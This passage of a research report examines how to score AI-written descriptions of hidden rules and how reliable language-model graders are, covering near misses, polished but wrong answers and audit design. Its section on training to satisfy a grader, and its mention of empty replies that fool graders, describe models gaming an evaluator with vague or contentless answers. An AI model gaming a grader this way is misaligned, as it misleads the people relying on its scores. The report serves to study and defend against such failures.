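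Both scores also depend on which inputs the marker uses. In a balanced sample, where the reference rule accepts half the triples, the agreement rate for "never decreasing" rises from 90.0% to 94.3% on average, and its overlap score rises from 54.5% to about 90%. The agreement rate for "no triple fits" falls to 50%, which is an improvement, but the overlap score for "any triple fits" rises from 12% over the whole domain to 50%. Although "never decreasing" is wrong about the same kind of triple in every case, its overlap score is 97.0% over the 8 million triples in the game of Jhaveri and colleagues, because ties are much rarer there.

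Some benchmarks choose inputs that are likely to trigger a rule. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) tests whether an agent has learned how a simulated business system responds to changes. Each test uses 150 actions, most of which trigger at least one rule. Random actions would mostly have no consequences, so good and bad descriptions would look alike.

In *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025), models have to find rules about toy trains, such as "the train has a yellow car". A program reports whether the model's rule classifies every train correctly and, separately, what share it classifies correctly. The task designer sets how many trains fit the correct rule and how many don't, and can pair each train that fits with a "mirror" train that differs only in the features the rule mentions, so that a vague guess is less likely to succeed. Even classifying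 every train correctly doesn't prove that the model's rule is equivalent to the correct one, since a wrong rule can fit all the trains in a small set.

### When too broad is worse than too narrow

A single score doesn't show which way a description is wrong. Two standard measures do:

- Precision is the share of inputs accepted by the candidate that the reference rule also accepts. It falls when a description is too broad.
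- Recall is the share of inputs accepted by the reference rule that the candidate also accepts. It falls when a description is too narrow.

"Even numbers rising by two" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.5%. "Never decreasing" has a precision of 54.5% and a recall of 100%. "The last number is 10" has a precision of 36% and a recall of 30%, so it both accepts triples that break the rule and misses triples that fit it. A marker would give the first description full marks on precision alone, and "any triple fits" full marks on recall alone.

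*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 scores for this weakness. The researchers took the correct description of what a neuron responds to and made it too narrow, by randomly removing half the inputs it covered, or too broad, by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Precision often failed to fall when the description was too narrow, and recall never fell when it was too broad. The agreement rate failed both tests, falling noticeably for only 24% of neurons when the description was too narrow and 70% when it was too broad. The overlap score passed both tests. So did F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that always ranks descriptions of the same rule in the same order as the overlap score.

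Most of the failures came from neurons that rarely fire. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on inputs the rule accepts and the accuracy on inputs it rejects, also failed, although researchers often use it for such cases. Suppose a rule accepts 1,000 of a million inputs, and a description accepts those and 1,000 more. Half of what the description accepts is wrong, and its overlap score is 50%, but its balanced accuracy is 99.95%.

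Which error is worse depends on how people will use the description. If a model describes which harmful requests it refuses, a description that is too broad is more dangerous, because developers will count on refusals that won't happen. If the model describes when it gives unsafe answers, a description that is too narrow is worse, because it omits some of those cases.

The marker can score a description by giving each kind of error a penalty and adding up the penalties. "Never decreasing" wrongly accepts 100 triples, and "even numbers rising by two" wrongly rejects 117. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, "never decreasing" scores slightly better. If a wrong acceptance carries twice the penalty of a wrong rejection, "never decreasing" scores worse, with a total of 200 against 117. The marker should set the penalties before seeing the descriptions.

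### Rubrics

All these scores require applying the description to inputs. When that is impractical, a grader can place the description on a scale. Zheng and colleagues used three levels for the rules in their text adventure:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2 | The description correctly explains how the guardian's features determine what the player must do |
| 1 | It is on the right lines but misses something important |
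| 0 | It gets the structure of the rule wrong |

The grader was a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, whose prompt defined each level and gave an example. To check it, two people independently rated 99 descriptions, 33 at each level. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.795. The grader's agreement was 0.84 with one person and 0.79 with the other, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. The players' real descriptions were less evenly spread across the levels, with many models averaging close to zero, so agreement on a typical batch could differ.

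The model grader belonged to the same family as one of the players, so it might have favoured that player. Zheng and colleagues point out that this player had some of the lowest scores, though that doesn't rule out a small advantage.

The middle level covers very different descriptions. The prompt's example of a 1 is a player who says that class and role both matter but isn't sure how they interact, which wouldn't help anyone choose a weapon. A player who states the main rule but misses the chirurgeon exception would probably also get a 1, although that description gives the right weapon six times out of nine. More levels can separate such cases, and the study of theories about how people choose uses five classes, but graders can disagree about each extra boundary.

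An average score doesn't show how many descriptions were fully right, partly right or wrong. Seven people tried the game, and on one type of rule they averaged 0.71 of the maximum, or 10 points out of 14. Five people could have explained the rule fully while two got it wrong, or three could have explained it fully while four got it partly right. Reporting how many descriptions received each score would distinguish these cases.

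### Crediting the parts of a rule

Another approach is to divide the rule into parts and give credit for each. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), which tests whether models can draw conclusions from data, compares the context, the variables and the relation. One of its examples is a claim that the number of cranes in part of the tundra rose about tenfold between 1995 and 2009. The context is the period, the variables are the number of cranes and the location, and the relation is the tenfold rise. *Agentics 2.0* (2026) explains that a language model scores each part and that the benchmark combines these scores into one from 0 to 100.

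*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the share of the true features that a model finds by the average correctness of the relationships it describes for those features. Suppose college admission depends on four features. If a model finds two of them, and its descriptions of their relationships score 1 and 0.5, its overall score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Naming irrelevant features doesn't lower the score, so it measures recall but not precision. *HypoBench* therefore also tests how well the descriptions predict new cases.

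Giving credit for each correct part shows what a player has noticed, but it can badly overstate how well the whole description works. For example, "red and below 7" and "red or below 7" share both conditions. In an ordinary deck with the ace as 1, the first accepts 12 cards and the second accepts 38, so they disagree about 26 of the 52 cards. A marker who counts only the conditions would still give one rule full marks as a description of the other, and a marker who also counts the connecting word would give it two-thirds. Separately rating how each feature affects a card's chance of passing may not help either, because being red makes a card more likely to pass under both rules.

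Model graders may also be less reliable on relationships, which distinguish "and" from "or", than on features. Liu and colleagues checked 100 pairs of descriptions. On whether a description contained a feature, kappa was 0.80 between two people and 0.71 between the people and GPT-4o. On whether the relationships were correct, kappa was 0.86 between the two people and 0.64 between the people and GPT-4o, using a version that penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

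Many descriptions get the relationship wrong. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) hides several rules in a large table of data and asks an AI agent to find them. A rule might be that customers who haven't bought anything for more than 47 days are six percentage points more likely to leave. The agent missed 172 of the 351 hidden rules. In 119 of those misses, it found a relevant variable but described the wrong kind of effect (87 cases) or the wrong size (32). Giving credit for variables would turn most of the 172 misses into partial successes. That would help someone improve the agent but mislead someone who wanted to use its conclusions.

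Partial credit can instead depend on behaviour. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* gives a discovered rule full credit if it reproduces the real rule's behaviour wherever the test exercises that rule. It gets partial credit if it is right everywhere it is tested but can't express one of the real rule's conditions. Under this standard, "red or below 7" would get no credit if the test included a red king.

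### Telling a grader to be strict

Telling a model grader in the prompt to score strictly can go badly wrong, as *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study concerned university exams rather than descriptions of rules. Language models graded the code that 570 students had written for a computer vision exam, using a rubric that gave marks for partly correct work. Two people had also graded every exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35.

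The researchers then added a preamble that told the model to be harsh, to award the lowest defensible score, and to "never give partial credit" if the code didn't run correctly. The preamble pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models out of the usable range, which the researchers defined as an average error below 8 marks. Three of the 14 gave almost every student zero. Larger models were not consistently more likely to stay in the usable range. None of the commercial models left it on this exam.

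The instructions to withhold credit did more harm than the harsh tone. Changing the word "harsh" made little difference, but the sentence about partial credit, which also contradicted the rubric, was enough by itself to make two of three models stop grading. In a hand-checked sample of work that two models had marked zero, 20% of one model's explanations and 43% of the other's still listed marks the student had earned.

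The effect varied between exams. On a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students, the same preamble made ten of the 17 models worse and seven better. The seven had been too generous, so the extra harshness partly cancelled their error. Training five small models on about 3,900 human-graded answers nearly removed their sensitivity to harsh wording.

These results may not carry over to rule descriptions, which are much shorter and often need only a yes or no. Jhaveri and colleagues also told their grader to be "strict", and its verdicts matched a person's 99% of the time, but their prompt had no scale of partial marks for that instruction to contradict. A marker who wants both a strict score and a graded one should therefore ask for them in separate prompts and check each against human marks.

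### What to report

A report should give the strict score, a graded score and the direction of the errors. For example, the description "never decreasing" is not equivalent to the reference rule. Its overlap score is 54.5% over the 1,000 triples, and it is too broad, with 100 wrong acceptances and no wrong rejections. The report should also state the set of inputs, because the same description scores 97.0% over the larger domain. If the graded score is an agreement rate, readers also need the rate for a description that accepts nothing.

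Habibullah and colleagues recommend reporting whether a grader's marks tend to be too high or too low, as well as the size of its errors. One commercial model had similar average errors with lenient and strict instructions, but it gave about 4 marks too many with the lenient instructions and about 5 too few with the strict ones.

A report on a set of descriptions should include separate counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected triples. If 50 descriptions each accept 100 triples too many and another 50 each reject 100 too many, the average number of triples accepted will be correct even though every description is wrong.

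## Whether graders accept well-written descriptions that are not equivalent

Suppose the reference rule is "strictly increasing" and a player writes, "The triple exhibits a monotonic ordering in which every element equals or exceeds its predecessor." This sounds expert and concerns the right feature, but the words "equals or" make it mean "never decreasing", so it wrongly includes 3, 3, 7. Another player writes "gets bigger every time", which is correct. A grader could be impressed by the longer description and overlook "equals or".

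Changing one word is often enough to produce a near miss, a description that looks almost identical to the reference rule but isn't equivalent to it. The table gives three examples, with counts over the 1,000 triples of whole numbers from 1 to 10.

| Reference rule | Near miss | Triples each accepts | Triples on which they differ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least two numbers are even | exactly two numbers are even | 500 and 375 | 125 | 2, 4, 6 |
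| the first number is even and the last is even | the first number is even or the last is even | 250 and 750 | 500 | 2, 5, 7 |
| each later number is larger than the previous one | each later number is larger than the first one | 120 and 285 | 165 | 2, 9, 5 |

A grader that accepts a well-written but slightly wrong description may overlook small errors regardless of style, or it may judge fluent writing more generously. Most available studies test only one of these weaknesses, and few concern descriptions of rules.

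### Two graders and 21 planted theories

The closest test comes from mathematics. Gao and Bi (2026), in *What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?*, asked whether a language model could discover a theorem from solved problems. They invented random processes, such as a ring of coloured beads in which neighbours swap places, and worked out an unpublished theorem about each. A model studied the problems and their answers, ran code on small cases, and wrote a note of up to two pages stating the general rule. The note is the candidate description, and Gao and Bi's theorem is the reference. For comparison, one set of problems used a known theorem about how many coin tosses it takes for a given pattern to appear.

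Two model graders, gpt-oss-120b and Muse Spark 1.3, compared 21 notes with the theorems without knowing which model had written each note. They put each note in one of five classes: the same, equivalent but differently formulated, a partial or special case, wrong but useful, or wrong. The graders agreed on the class for only 10 of the 21 notes. Kappa was 0.11, and merging the five classes into three raised it only to 0.18.

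Gao and Bi also measured each note's usefulness by giving it to another model, Qwen3-14B, and counting how many new problems that model solved. The table gives the rank correlation between each grader's classes and the notes' usefulness. A value of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means they are opposite.

| Problems | Notes | Same class from both graders | gpt-oss-120b and usefulness | Muse Spark 1.3 and usefulness |
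|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping beads | 9 | 4 | not testable | not testable |
| Colliding particles | 6 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Coin patterns | 6 | 3 | −0.62 | 0.66 |

On the particle problems, both graders recognised the two notes that let the solver answer almost everything correctly. Both also rejected a note whose confidently stated but false formula cut the solver's success from 37% to 1%.

On the coin problems, gpt-oss-120b called two notes equivalent to the theorem, but the solver got at most 58% right with either of them, compared with 56% with no note and 91% with the real theorem. These two look like false acceptances. The grader called another note partial, although the solver got 96% right with it. The correlation between grades and solver accuracy was −0.62. With six notes, it would have to be about 0.89 in either direction to be clearly different from chance, so it doesn't show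 that this grader generally gives worse notes higher grades.

One note on the bead problems correctly gave the probability of an arrangement as a product of weights, one for each pair of neighbours, but it gave the wrong condition for finding the weights. The solver got 0% right with this note and 82% with the real theorem. Both graders rated the note "partial", which is fair, but a scheme that gives half a mark for "partial" would give credit for a rule the solver could not use.

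A rule can be equivalent to the theorem and still be less useful to the solver. In a fourth set of problems, the rules in two notes gave the same results as the theorem on all 90 problems when followed literally. The solver still got no more than 59% right with either note, compared with 78% with the human-written theorem, mainly because it often ran out of space before finishing. The only grader used on this set, gpt-oss-120b, judged just one of that model's three notes equivalent, so it rejected at least one whose rule had matched the theorem on all 90 problems.

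### Changing one part of a formula

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested more directly whether graders notice small errors. They paired English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language for statements with words like "every", "some", "and" and "not". Half of the 2,000 formulas in their hardest set were correct, and each of the others differed from a correct formula by one edit, such as a reversed "if", a missing condition, an added "not", or "some" in place of "every". Graders saw each pair and had to accept or reject it.

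The table compares the results with those for shorter sentences from an existing dataset, ProofWriter.

| Grader | Short sentences: correct formulas accepted | Short sentences: altered formulas rejected | Long sentences: correct formulas accepted | Long sentences: altered formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.1% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority vote of three small models | 99.4% | 61.1% | 99.9% | 26.8% |

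On the long sentences, the best grader accepted half of the wrong formulas. Taking a vote among the three graders made this worse, because the other two accepted nearly every formula. A test with only correct formulas would have made all three graders look almost perfect.

These graders have only about 4 to 7 billion parameters, and much larger models would probably do better. The experiment shows that graders can overlook small errors, but it doesn't test whether polished writing makes them do so, because the formulas have no prose style. Still, a grader has more chances to miss an error in a long description with eight conditions than in "strictly increasing", so a grader that has passed a test on short rules also needs to be tested on long ones.

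### Polished proofs with basic errors

Mathematical proofs provide stronger evidence about polish. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) collected 435 proofs that language models had written for competition problems. Experts marked each from 0 to 7. The researchers then had several models mark the same proofs, with and without a reference proof and a marking scheme. The table gives the models' average difference from the experts' marks.

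| Grader | No reference material | Reference proof and marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 too high | 0.01 too low |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 too high | 0.30 too high |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 too high | 0.63 too high |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 too high | 0.73 too high |
| GPT-4o | 2.61 too high | 1.82 too high |

Without reference material, every grader marked too generously, most of all on bad proofs. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which o3's marks with and without the material differed most. Of these, 80% had a sophisticated presentation but a fundamental logical error. One such proof got 7 out of 7 from o3 without the material and 1 with it, after o3 noticed that an inequality failed for some values.

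A marker who compares rule descriptions always has the reference rule, so the right-hand column is more relevant. With the reference, o3's average error nearly disappeared, but GPT-4o's marks were still far too high. Even the best system, which took the median of five marks from o3, sometimes gave high marks to proofs whose structure followed the marking scheme but whose central claim was false. It also accepted elaborate methods without checking that they applied.

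However, this system marked 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low and 10.8% more than a point too high. It sometimes took off marks for skipping trivial steps or for an early mistake that the finished proof had corrected. So good presentation can hide an error, but it doesn't make this grader too generous on average. The experts could consult an AI-generated judgement while marking, which may have brought their marks closer to the models'.

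### Short answers, empty answers and style

Descriptions of rules are usually closer in length to short exam answers than to proofs. In *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning*, Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 wrong answers to basic science questions and had three small models grade them. Mistral-7B accepted 30% of them, Phi-4-mini 10%, and Qwen2.5-7B none. With only 20 answers, Mistral's true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%, but it is clearly too high for marking descriptions of rules.

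The same study tested style while keeping the meaning fixed. The researchers rewrote 40 correct answers with errors typical of people writing in a second language, such as missing articles, and told the graders to ignore grammar. Qwen2.5-7B accepted all 40 originals but rejected two of the rewritten versions, and it was less confident about 95% of them. Two rejections could be due to chance, but the consistent drop in confidence suggests that the instruction to ignore grammar didn't fully work. Fluent wrong answers had no clear advantage. Mistral accepted 30% of the wrong answers in standard English and 25% of the rewritten ones, a difference of one answer.

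Graders sometimes accept answers that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* reports tests of graders from 2025 on replies such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. On one set of questions, a grader based on Qwen2.5-72B accepted such replies about half the time. Leaving the question out of the prompt reduced this to about 5%, but the same change helped much less on another set of questions.

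*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested a model of the same size and family, with a reference answer and a rubric in its prompt. The model rejected more than 90% of replies that had no content or asked for a good mark. Some of the replies it accepted passed because it worked out the correct answer from the reference and credited the student with it. A grader could likewise read the correct rule into a vague description.

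Deng and colleagues also made small changes to real answers, and found that replacing words with synonyms reduced the grader's accuracy more than adding typing errors did. But an automatic tool chose the synonyms, and some changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader was sometimes right to reject the altered answer. A test like this needs someone to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

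Longer descriptions may also have an unfair advantage. Meng, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Detection Rule Generation as a Unified Task*, told a model not to favour rules for detecting cyberattacks just because they were long. The model agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But it only chose the better of two rules, so it could have agreed with the experts and still mistaken a similar rule for an equivalent one. The researchers also didn't test the model without the instruction about length.

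### Graders that are too strict

Other graders mainly make the opposite mistake. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) had six models compare formulas with reference formulas. The formulas described what groups of agents can achieve over time. Experts labelled 598 of the pairs, and the models' agreement with them ranged from a kappa of 0.16 for GPT-5.2 to 0.59 for Llama-3.3-70B, which also graded number triples for Jhaveri and colleagues. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagreed, so agreement on a typical batch would be higher.

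GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 often rejected a formula because it used a different but reasonable name, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged". Among the checked formulas that both GPT models rejected and Llama accepted, the experts considered 160 correct and 26 wrong. The GPT models were therefore much too strict, but Llama also accepted some formulas it should have rejected.

Graders of factual answers can be too strict as well. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested three graders that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the graders gave wrong answers average scores of 0.03 to 0.07 but marked correct answers down by an average of 0.16 to 0.20. Many of the correct answers were missing from the lists. A complete reference rule doesn't have this problem, so a grader of rules may be less strict.

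These results don't establish how often a strong current model would accept a description that is close to a short rule but not equivalent to it. None of the studies took pairs of rule descriptions, varied how well they were written without changing their meaning, and measured how often graders accepted the wrong descriptions. Jhaveri and colleagues found 99% agreement between their grader and a person on simple number rules, but they did not report how many of the wrong descriptions were close to correct.

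### Why small error rates matter

Even if a grader is usually right, many of the descriptions it accepts can be wrong when few descriptions are correct. Suppose 5 of 100 descriptions are correct, and the grader misjudges 5% of correct descriptions and 5% of wrong ones. On average, it accepts 4.75 of the 5 correct descriptions and 4.75 of the 95 wrong ones, so half of the descriptions it accepts are wrong.

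More generally, let *p* be the share of descriptions that are correct, *a* the false acceptance rate (the share of wrong descriptions that the grader accepts) and *b* the false rejection rate (the share of correct descriptions that it rejects). The grader accepts a share *A* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* of all descriptions, and (1 − *p*)*a*/*A* of those are wrong. If *a* and *b* are both 5%, the share of accepted descriptions that are wrong is 5% when half of all descriptions are correct, 17% when 20% are correct, and 84% when 1% are correct. The problem is therefore worst for hard rules and weak players, where few descriptions are correct.

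Real error rates give similar results. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's verdicts on answers to legal questions with people's. People considered 72.0% of the answers correct and 28.0% wrong. The model accepted 3.2% of the wrong answers (0.9% of all answers) and rejected 15% of the correct ones (10.8% of all answers). Because most answers were correct, only 1.4% of those it accepted were wrong. If only 5% had been correct and the error rates had stayed the same, about 42% of the accepted answers would have been wrong.

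Someone who knows both of a grader's error rates can correct its average score with the formula *p* = (*A* − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), where *p* is the corrected share of equivalent descriptions, *A* is the share the grader accepts, *a* is the share of non-equivalent descriptions it accepts, and *b* is the share of equivalent descriptions it rejects. If the grader accepts 9.5% of descriptions and both error rates are 5%, the corrected share is 4.5/90, or 5%. The correction doesn't show which descriptions are wrong, and it works only if the error rates were measured on similar descriptions. If one model writes more near misses than another, using the same rates for both could reverse their ranking.

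When a player can pass a game with any one of several guesses, each wrong guess is another chance to pass. Suppose a player truly solves 40% of games and makes 20 wrong guesses in each of the others. If the grader's errors are independent, a 1% false acceptance rate lets the player pass 18% of those other games, which raises its measured success rate to about 51%. A 5% rate raises it to about 78%. Real errors are rarely independent, and a player will gain even more if the wrong guess it makes most often is one that the grader accepts.

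### What an audit measures

Jhaveri and colleagues audited equal numbers of accepted and rejected descriptions. This is a good way to check accepted descriptions when they are rare, but the audit's overall error rate is not the false acceptance rate. Suppose a grader has judged 10,000 descriptions, and a person checks 100 from each group:

| | Accepted by the grader | Rejected by the grader |
|---|---|---|
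| All descriptions | 500 | 9,500 |
| Descriptions checked | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 2 | 1 |
| Estimated wrong verdicts overall | 10 | 95 |

The grader was right about 197 of the 200 checked descriptions (98.5%). Scaling up each group gives an estimated 9,415 wrong descriptions, of which the grader accepted 10, and 585 correct descriptions, of which it rejected 95. This is a false acceptance rate of about 0.1% and a false rejection rate of about 16%. The false rejection rate is very uncertain because it depends on a single error in 100 checks.

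Despite its low false acceptance rate, the grader could still be bad at rejecting near misses. If only 50 of the wrong descriptions were near misses and all ten false acceptances were among them, the grader would have accepted 20% of the near misses. A new model that wrote more near misses would then get many more undeserved marks.

Feng and colleagues used a more informative sample. They had people label all 167 answers on which their own grader disagreed with any of three others, plus 233 chosen at random from the remaining 831. They gave the randomly chosen answers an average weight of about 3.6 so that these also represented the unchecked ones. This concentrates human effort where errors are likely and still gives error rates for the whole set. A marker could likewise read every rule description on which a text grader and a comparison of programs disagree, plus a weighted random sample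 of the rest.

### Training a model to satisfy a grader

A grader's errors matter more when it is used to select or train models, because a wrong description that passes gets the same reward as a correct one. Suppose a model can find the right rule in 10% of games, while a certain kind of vague, impressive description passes in 30%. Training that rewards acceptance will favour the vague description. The grader's false acceptance rate could have been only 1% before training, because the model rarely wrote such descriptions then.

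Selecting the best of several answers creates a milder version of this pressure. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, then used different graders to choose one proof per problem. Always choosing the best proof would have given an average score of 4.62 out of 7. A grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect chose proofs averaging 2.48, while the choices of the best grader, which had the reference material and used the full scale, averaged 4.14. So a good grader can withstand some selection, but training may involve many thousands of attempts, which give a model far more chances to find a weakness in the grader.

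Clark and Katz let a model revise 500 rejected formulas up to three times and tested the revisions with an exact check. When the model was only told to try again, 4.8% of the formulas eventually passed, compared with 22.8% when it was given a short diagnosis of the error and 62.6% when it was shown the formulas for acceptable readings. Revision is fairly safe here because a formula passes only if it is equivalent to one of the sentence's derived readings. A model grader could overlook errors in some revised formulas and pass them. In a rule-discovery game, showing the model an acceptable formula would also give away the answer.

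### Catching near misses

A marker can test a grader on near misses before using it. If the reference rules exist as code, this takes four steps:

1. Change one condition in each rule, such as "at least" to "exactly".
2. Run both versions over the domain, and discard any change that makes no difference.
3. Write the altered rule in words, once plainly and once in polished prose, and do the same for the original rule.
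4. Report how often the grader accepts the altered rules and rejects the original ones, separately for each style.

The second step removes equivalent pairs, such as "at least three triangles" and "exactly three triangles" in the rock task. The third step includes correct descriptions to catch graders that reject every near miss but also reject many paraphrases, as GPT-5.2 might. If a grader accepts none of 300 near misses, its false acceptance rate on similar ones is probably below 1%.

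Another option is to ask the grader for a counterexample, an input on which the two descriptions give different answers. For "each later number is larger than the first one", the grader might give 2, 9, 5. The marker can run the reference code, which rejects this triple, and ask a person or another model whether the description accepts it. A confirmed counterexample shows that the descriptions are not equivalent, but failing to find one doesn't show that they are, because the grader may have missed it.

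Clark and Katz describe a system, CLOVER, that combines these roles. A solver finds a situation where two translations disagree, and a language model decides which translation is right. This is easier than judging equivalence from the texts alone, because the model has to consider only one situation. None of the studies above measured how much asking a grader for counterexamples reduces false acceptance.

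Running the rules is better where possible. In Clark and Katz's test, a program derived the possible readings of each sentence from a hand-written grammar, and a solver compared them with the formula. This method was correct on all 2,000 long pairs, while the best model grader was correct on 74.4% of them. But it covers only a limited range of English, and it gave no verdict on 22% of the correct formulas from ProofWriter, so a marker would need another method for those.

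Running a model grader repeatedly on the same answer is a weaker safeguard. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and withheld verdicts when the runs disagreed. Even with the strictest requirement for agreement, the grader gave verdicts on 85.6% of the answers, and 18.9% of those verdicts were wrong.

The simplest remaining check is to have a person read every accepted description. In the example with 5 correct descriptions out of 100, the grader accepts fewer than ten, so this takes less than a tenth of the work of marking them all. Human raters also miss small differences, so the person should see the reference rule and look for an input on which it and the description give different results. The person should also check a random sample of the rejected descriptions, since the grader may have wrongly rejected some.
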